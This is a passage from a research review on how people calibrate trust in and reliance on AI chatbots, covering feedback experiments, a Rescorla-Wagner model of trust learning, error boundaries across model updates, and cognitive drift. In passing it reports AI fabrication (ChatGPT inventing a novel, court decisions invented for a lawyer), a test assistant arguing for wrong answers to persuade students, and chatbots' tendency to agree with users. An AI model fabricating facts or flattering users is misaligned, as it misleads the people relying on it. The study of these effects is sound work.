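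All these designs take up people's time, which over-reliance scores leave out. Suppose that only 5 of 100 figures are wrong and the analyst needs five minutes to check each figure. Using the earlier numbers, she spends 500 minutes to save 240. If she could use the model's confidence to pick out 15 figures that include three of the five errors, checking only those would take 75 minutes and save 144. As models make fewer mistakes, forcing people to check everything becomes harder to justify, but interrupting them to check the outputs most likely to be wrong can still be worthwhile.

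### Reflective prompts in search and chat

A gentler approach is to remind people to think without delaying them. The randomly placed hedges in Kim and colleagues' fictional AI search engine worked partly by prompting some people to search the web themselves.

Schneider and Kharlamova (2025), in *Mind Over Machine*, tried something similar in a chatbot. ChatGPT displays an easily overlooked notice that it can make mistakes. In their pilot study, people who saw a more noticeable version took longer to respond and took more steps to regulate their own work, which Schneider and Kharlamova interpret as better monitoring and control. But the extra time is worthwhile only if people spend it on answers that need it. A notice that looks the same under every answer doesn't help them identify those answers, and they may stop noticing it after a week.

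Questions about the content could be more useful than general warnings. Danry and colleagues reported in 2023 that people judged the logic of arguments more accurately when an AI phrased its explanations as questions than when it told them the reasons. A question such as "Does this law apply to your city?" gives the analyst something specific to look up. The planning scaffold described earlier also used questions, but before the AI had written anything.

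### Feedback on one's own use of AI

Even a correct AI answer can harm learning if it replaces practice. Riva and colleagues describe a trial in which some of almost a thousand high-school students could use a GPT-4 tutor without restrictions. Their practice grades were 48% higher than those of students who never had the tutor, but they did 17% worse on a later exam without AI. In another study, 52 software developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI averaged about 50% on a later quiz, compared with about 67% for those who didn't.

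One remedy is to stop the AI from giving full answers. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues looked for another that would leave the choice to the learner. *Designing Against Deskilling* reports their preregistered experiment from August 2026, in which 704 British adults practised ten problems in fraction arithmetic and then took a six-question test without help. During practice, most had an AI assistant built on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, which offered guidance by default and gave the full answer only when explicitly asked.

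Some participants received feedback after each practice problem. A short AI-written message described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding in later problems. It didn't tell them what to do next. A chart placed their work on a scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant".

A second group received points, with no cash value, for working independently. A correct answer earned 10 points if they had used no help or only general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. A third group received both the feedback and the reward, a fourth had the assistant without either, and a fifth practised without AI.

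| | Problems with a request for the full answer | Score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI and reward | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and reward | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for the full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of getting a test question right by about half (odds ratio 1.51). The differences look smaller as percentages. Across the groups with and without the reward, feedback reduced requests for full answers from about 17% of problems to 12% and raised test scores from about 60% to 66%, a gain of about a third of a question on a six-question test.

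The evidence is moderate. The researchers had planned to look only for effects in the direction they predicted, and both results were statistically significant in that analysis. But the 95% ranges run from 0.22 to 1.00 for requests and from 0.98 to 2.33 for the test, so both results would have narrowly missed the usual standard for significance in a stricter, two-directional analysis. Participants took the test straight after practice, so it is unknown whether the benefit would last. People who received feedback did about as well as people who had practised without AI, so feedback may have prevented a small loss without improving on ordinary practice.

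The reward had no reliable effect on requests for full answers or on test scores, but it did reduce overall use of the assistant. People with the reward asked for help of any kind on only 77% as many problems as people with the assistant alone. They still requested the full answer on 63% of the problems where they used the assistant, compared with 51% for people given feedback. People lost no points for asking for guidance, but the reward seems to have discouraged them from using the assistant in general instead of steering them towards its more useful forms of help. Points worth money might have had a different effect.

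Having the assistant did no reliable harm by itself, unlike in the study of high-school students, probably because people had to ask for full answers and only 39% of those with the assistant alone ever did. The more often participants asked, the worse they did on the test, but they may have asked because they already found fractions harder.

### Better decisions without better self-knowledge

Feedback on how participants used AI didn't measurably improve how well they judged themselves. After practising, participants predicted their test scores, and during the test they rated their confidence in each answer. The groups didn't differ reliably in how accurate their predictions were or in how well they could tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

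This can happen because a decision depends on more than a person's estimate of their own ability. The feedback reminded people that a full answer would deprive them of practice. In the earlier example, the analyst should let the chatbot draft her section if the practice is worth 20 minutes to her, and write it herself if it is worth 40. A reminder of what she needs to know for the committee could raise that value from 20 minutes to 40, even if she is no better at predicting how well she will do.

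Feedback may also have interrupted a habit of asking for full answers. About the same share of people asked for at least one full answer whether or not they received feedback. After asking for one, people without feedback asked for another on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback. In the terms used at the start, control improved without any visible change in monitoring. Monitoring can also improve without control, as when participants who read better-worded explanations estimated the AI's accuracy better but chose answers that were no more accurate.

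People may have asked for fewer answers only because they didn't want to see "Mostly the assistant" on the chart. If so, the effect might disappear once the chart is removed. The experiment could also easily have missed a small improvement in self-knowledge, because each person made just one prediction and rated six answers.

Changing people's behaviour without improving their self-knowledge has limited value, because the change is poorly targeted. A general reminder to practise more goes both to someone who has mastered division, who loses little by asking for the answer to a problem, and to someone who wrongly thinks she has mastered it, who loses practice she needs.

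The experiment also provides little evidence about catching errors, because the researchers had tuned the assistant to give correct answers. But the same kind of feedback would suit the decision to check. A chatbot could tell the analyst that she had accepted nine of its last ten legal claims without opening a source, and that two of those would end up in a published brief. This would not teach her any housing law, but it would give her a good reason to send those two to the lawyer.

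## How trust changes with experience

Whether a five-minute check is worthwhile depends on how often the chatbot is wrong, and the analyst can find that out only by using it and learning whether its answers were right. Counting right and wrong answers would give her its overall error rate. To learn how well its stated confidence predicts accuracy, she needs separate counts for answers it stated confidently and answers it didn't. To learn which kinds of question it gets wrong, she has to guess what those questions have in common and then see enough mistakes to test the guess.

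### A model of learning from right and wrong answers

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, describe this learning with two quantities. Baseline trust, *b*, is how much a user believes the AI whatever confidence it states. Sensitivity, *w*, is how strongly her belief depends on that stated confidence. Together they give her user confidence in answer *t*:

logit(vₜ) = bₜ + wₜ × logit(cₜ)

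Here c is the AI's stated confidence, v is the probability she assigns to the AI being right, and logit(p) is again the logarithm of p / (1 − p). If b = 0 and w = 1, her probability equals the AI's stated confidence. If w is 0, she ignores that confidence, and if w is negative, she believes the AI less as its stated confidence rises.

She then learns whether the answer was right (g = 1) or wrong (g = 0). The difference between this outcome and her expectation is the prediction error, δ, and it changes both quantities:

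δₜ = gₜ − vₜ

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + α_b × δₜ

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + α_w × δₜ × logit(cₜ)

This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists first used to explain conditioning. The learning rates, α, set how much she adjusts after one outcome. Li and Steyvers let the rates differ between b and w, and also between right and wrong answers, so each person has four rates.

Suppose a user starts with b and w both at 0.6, close to the averages that the researchers estimated, and works with an overconfident AI. The average learning rates for people in that position were 0.46 for b after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a right one, and 0.05 and 0.55 for w. The AI's first answer comes with 70% confidence, which has a logit of 0.85. Her belief is 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 1.11 on the logit scale, or 75%. The answer is wrong, so δ is −0.75. Baseline trust falls by 0.46 × 0.75 = 0.35, and sensitivity falls by only 0.05 × 0.75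 × 0.85 = 0.03. Two more answers continue the pattern:

| AI's confidence | User confidence | Outcome | b afterwards | w afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | Wrong | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 82% | Right | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| 60% | 65% | Wrong | 0.01 | 0.78 |

The AI's mistakes mostly lower her general trust, while its correct answer at 90% confidence leads her to treat high confidence as a sign that it is right. At the start, she would have judged the AI more likely right than wrong whenever it stated more than 27% confidence, but after three answers it has to state more than 50%.

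### Fifty answers with immediate feedback

Li and Steyvers fitted the model to an experiment with 200 people. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots for a second, saw the AI's choice of the most common colour and its confidence, and judged whether the AI was right. They got immediate feedback and earned a cent for each correct judgement. The colours were equally common, so only the AI's confidence could help them judge. The AI was right half the time in all four groups.

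| Group | Typical AI confidence when right | Typical AI confidence when wrong | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. Their average baseline trust (b) had fallen to −1.9 and their w had risen to about 2.8, which puts their cutoff at 66% confidence, below the best possible cutoff of about 73%. With the underconfident AI, baseline trust rose, and it changed most after right answers. Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn fastest from the outcomes that reveal most about the AI's bias. However, they estimated the unequal learning rates from the same choices the rates are meant to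 explain, so the rates describe the learning well but don't independently test its cause.

Many people did not learn how to use the reversed AI. In that group, 44% were still right on no more than 60% of the last twenty trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. This 44% ended with an average sensitivity (w) near zero. They had stopped believing the AI's confidence but hadn't worked out that they should believe the opposite. Those who did learn ended with an average w of −2.15.

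So people can correct for an AI that always sounds too sure, if they learn the outcome every time. Real chatbots are harder to learn from because their confidence is a weaker signal. In this experiment, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.99 by the formula given earlier), whereas models answering factual questions usually reach 0.70 to 0.85. At that level, many outcomes would be misleading, and learning would presumably take more than fifty answers. Participants also had nothing else to focus on, and the experiment took about nine minutes.

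### Beliefs that stay put

People often report the same belief after an answer as before it, although according to the model belief moves at least slightly every time. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed data from 240 people who worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 answers, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases they repeated their previous estimate exactly.

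Rounding may explain some of the unchanged reports. Suppose someone believes the AI is right 70% of the time and gives that belief the weight of ten past answers. One more right answer should raise her estimate to 73%, and a wrong one should lower it to 64%. Someone who thinks in tens might not move the slider for three points. Consistent with this, people reported changes more often when the outcome was further from what they expected. But rounding is unlikely to explain everything. The participants who never changed their answer began about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy and finished just as far away, while the others narrowed the gap from about 30 points to 21. Neither AI literacy nor enjoyment of hard thinking predicted who would keep the same answer throughout a task.

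People also apply what they have learned from one task to others where it may not hold. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), the original study of these data, found that participants carried their beliefs from one task to the next. The analyst who has found the chatbot reliable on rents may therefore trust it on law before it has answered any legal questions.

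### When nobody marks the answers

Experiments by Jones and colleagues show that feedback matters a great deal. In the experiment mentioned earlier, students discussed four questions with an assistant that was either always right or always wrong. On a fifth question, which each student had already answered correctly and with great confidence, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

| Students persuaded on the fifth question | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
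|---|---|---|
| Told the correct answers along the way | 67% | 21% |
| Not told | 38% | 48% |

Only students who had learned the correct answers treated the two assistants differently. The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Feedback also had a drawback, because it showed students that the helpful assistant had a perfect record, and two thirds of them then gave up a correct answer they had been sure of. An assistant's good record gives people reason to expect its next answer to be right, but it doesn't help them spot a wrong one.

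In two earlier experiments, the final question was one the student felt unsure about. Without feedback, the assistant persuaded about 90% of students regardless of how accurate it had been. With feedback, it persuaded 95% after four right answers and 61% after four wrong ones. The students seem to have started with high trust, which fell when they saw mistakes. Even without feedback, they rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong somewhat more often (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed it just as readily.

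### Learning where a system fails, and losing it in an update

Knowing where an AI fails is more useful than knowing how often. In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong, which the researchers called its error boundary. In their game, an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a right judgement and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so players who accepted every judgement would break even on average, and the only way to profit was to learn when it failed.

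For one player, Marvin failed on small circles. The player first learned to reject small red ones, lost money on small blue ones, learned to reject those too, and then mistakenly accepted another red one. It took the player about 45 rounds to treat all small circles alike. Players did better when a short rule described the errors, and when Marvin failed every time the rule applied. When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects the rule covered and 15% of the others, the share of players making the best choice barely rose above half. The researchers dropped the worst-performing quarter of players as likely spam, so the results probably overstate how well people learn.

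A language model's mistakes are probably most like those in the last case. The model may get many questions about recent housing law wrong and still get some right, and it may answer the same question differently on another day. The analyst can learn that legal claims are riskier than summaries, but she is unlikely to find a rule as simple as "small circles".

What people learn about an AI's errors can also become outdated when the AI is updated. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues replaced an AI called Marvin halfway through 150 rounds with a version that was right 85% of the time. Players earned more when the new version made errors only where the old one had, but when it made errors in new places, they earned less than players who had kept the old, less accurate version. They could lose earnings because the rule they had learned no longer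 told them which recommendations to accept. A player who knew exactly where the old version failed would accept its recommendations for 80% of objects and earn an average of 3.2 cents a round. If she used the same rule after the update and the new errors fell evenly across all objects, 15% of the recommendations she accepted would be wrong, and her average would fall to 0.8 cents.

Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score:

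compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

The researchers trained pairs of classifiers to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, using 200 examples for the first version and 5,000 for the second. The second was always more accurate, but its compatibility with the first was only 0.40 to 0.76. They found that developers could often gain some compatibility, with little loss of accuracy, by penalising new errors during training.

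An update can have a high compatibility score and still cause a serious problem. In an example from the paper, a doctor has learned to trust an AI's predictions about elderly patients and no longer checks them. A new version raises accuracy from 95% to 98%, and its compatibility score could be as high as 98%, but all its errors are now about elderly patients. If a tenth of her patients are elderly, one in five of the predictions she no longer checks is wrong.

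These classifiers had only one task, and the players were judging coloured shapes, so the size of the effect may not carry over to chatbots. The same logic applies, though, and a chatbot's user may not know that the model has changed.

### What a year of ordinary use looks like

Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, analysed 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT histories of 36 American undergraduates over an academic year. The students often corrected the chatbot when something visibly failed, by pasting in error messages or by telling it that an answer was wrong and asking again. But they rarely went from correcting one answer to doubting the system. Only 7 of the 36 questioned whether its answers could be trusted, with messages such as "are you sure its not piedmont", and none asked which version of the model they were using.

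Some students quit after ChatGPT gave them poor answers. One asked for recent young-adult novels, and ChatGPT invented one, complete with a plot and a publication date. When the student asked where to find it, ChatGPT could suggest only bookshops and libraries. The student asked one unrelated question and stopped. Ammari and colleagues interpret such exits as a tacit calibration of trust. That may be right, but a student who leaves without learning that the book doesn't exist has received no feedback on the answer. The chat logs can't settle this, because students may have checked many answers elsewhere without mentioning it in the chat.

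Errors that never surface slow learning and can also lead people to the wrong conclusion. Suppose the chatbot makes 100 legal claims over a year and 10 are wrong, so its true accuracy is 90%. The analyst checks the 20 claims she finds most doubtful and catches three errors. The other seven cause no trouble that she hears about. If she counts every claim that caused no trouble as right, the chatbot seems 97% accurate. If she counts only the claims she checked, it seems 85% accurate, which is too low because she picked the most doubtful ones.

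She could get an unbiased estimate by checking a random sample of claims, including ones she doesn't doubt. In the earlier example, checking a figure was worthwhile when more than about 10% of figures were wrong. To be 95% sure that the error rate is below 10%, she would need 29 random checks in a row without finding a mistake, which would take nearly two and a half hours at five minutes each. She couldn't assume that the result still held after an update. A team could do this more easily than one person by pooling its checks.

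### A theory of gradual drift

Li and Steyvers's participants got better with practice, but Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, worry that long use of chatbots could have the opposite effect. Their framework begins with how a user and a chatbot adapt to each other, which they call entanglement. A user's beliefs shape what she asks. The chatbot adapts its replies to her wording, preferences and past conversations, and tends to agree with her. Those replies then shape her next question. As the exchanges become smoother, she may consider fewer alternatives and grow more confident, even if she has learned nothing new.

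The framework predicts two kinds of slow change. Cognitive drift is a change in what the user believes, how sure she is and how much evidence she thinks she needs. Behavioural drift is a change in what she does, such as delegating more, checking less or repeating AI-supported claims to others. For example, someone who starts by using a chatbot to explore arguments about rent control might later post its conclusions unchecked. Neither kind of drift has to be harmful, since learning is also a gradual change. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues are concerned about changes that people don't notice and that leave them more confident but no better informed. Such changes could happen even if every answer were accurate.

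They suggest four moments at which users could step in, each with simple if–then rules that take little effort to remember.

| Moment | What to notice | An if–then rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting | Am I using the AI out of habit, and what would a mistake cost? | If the decision has real-world consequences, then I will also consult an independent source. |
| While confidence forms | Did I become sure very quickly? | If an answer feels unusually smooth and convincing, then I will ask for the strongest counterargument. |
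| When drift could show, over days or weeks | Do I keep asking the same thing in the same terms? | If I catch myself rephrasing one question again and again, then I will stop or ask how my framing might mislead me. |
| Before acting | Does checking feel unnecessary? | If the stakes are high, then I will wait and take a second look before I act. |

The first and last rules resemble the checking rule in the previous section and are sensible whether or not drift occurs. The middle two are more doubtful. A chatbot can argue fluently against right answers as well as wrong ones, so a counterargument may lower the analyst's confidence in both. The counterargument would help most if it named something she could look up. Rephrasing is also an ambiguous sign, because the students Ammari and colleagues studied rephrased questions to repair bad answers, which is often the right thing to do.

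### How much of this is conjecture?

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues report no experiment of their own, and their examples of harm are individual cases, such as a lawyer who cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Only some parts of their argument have other support. Chatbots tend to agree with users, and in the income-guessing experiment described earlier, people's confidence moved towards the AI's within a single session. But no study in these sources has followed users for months and shown that their standards of evidence fell, that they checked less than they should, or that the four rules prevented either.

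The few studies of repeated use address parts of the theory. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people rated a chatbot as more competent and useful over several sessions, felt closer to it and told it more about themselves, whether or not it was personalised. This fits the idea of drift, but people may also have found the chatbot more useful because they had learned how to use it.

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes several other studies. Logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time, although they recognised its imperfections. Among chess players who received AI feedback, some improved and others stagnated, depending on how they chose to engage with it. According to the paper, studies like these examine whether people rely on AI appropriately, but not whether they can still reason as well without it. Experienced users of Claude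 Code, who approve fewer steps but interrupt more often, may simply have changed how they supervise it.

Surveys taken at a single point in time can't show how trust changes with experience. Among 115 mostly young adults in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), frequent users trusted ChatGPT more, and those who reported a better understanding of language models trusted it less. Use may build trust, or people who trust ChatGPT may use it more. People's reports of how much they check AI output are also unreliable. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), some participants said they verified everything but accepted AI summaries uncritically.

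A study of drift, like the survey of knowledge workers, would have to record the chatbot's accuracy, because someone who checks less after a year may have drifted or may have learned correctly that her chatbot is seldom wrong. In Li and Steyvers's model, both would appear as a rise in baseline trust. Chatbots have improved so quickly that some decline in checking is probably justified.

### Teaching habits or changing the interface

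Most of the designs described so far change the interface. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues instead favour "boosting", which means teaching people skills and routines they can reuse on their own. In principle, boosting should last longer, because an if–then rule works with any chatbot and doesn't disappear when a company redesigns its product. But the user has to remember the rule at the right moment, usually when an answer looks fine and she is in a hurry. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues list "washing out" over repeated use as something researchers need to test.

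An interface can show a warning every time, but users may stop reading it, and they lose its help if the feature is removed. An interface may also change how much people trust an AI without changing how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked each claim in an AI's answers about research papers to the evidence for it. The 26 participants trusted the AI less than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. A study this small could have missed a modest effect.

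Interface changes have more evidence behind them because researchers have tested more of them and measured what people did, but the results are mixed and few of the experiments lasted beyond one session. No trial has tested the four if–then rules. The closest support for boosting comes from work described earlier, in which short training improved people's calibration, and people who had used a planning scaffold wrote somewhat better prompts after it was removed. These results are promising, but the benefits appeared soon after the training or within the same session, so they don't show that a habit lasts through months of deadlines.

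The two approaches can also be combined. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues suggest "self-nudging", in which people change their own surroundings. The analyst could write a standing instruction for her chatbot to name the weakest claim in every draft and say how to check it. She would only have to do this once, though she might start to skim the warnings. Biswas and colleagues propose that systems show users a running summary of the AI's performance, because a single outcome often doesn't change the beliefs people report. They haven't tested this, but it addresses the problem the experiments show most clearly, that people without feedback can't tell a good adviser from a bad one. The summary would have to use real outcomes, such as the lawyer's corrections, and start over whenever the model changed.

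Updates also affect what is worth teaching. A lesson such as "This chatbot is good on rents and weak on law" may be true in March but not by June. An analyst who is taught to check a few random claims every month, and more after an update, would be able to find out whether it still holds.
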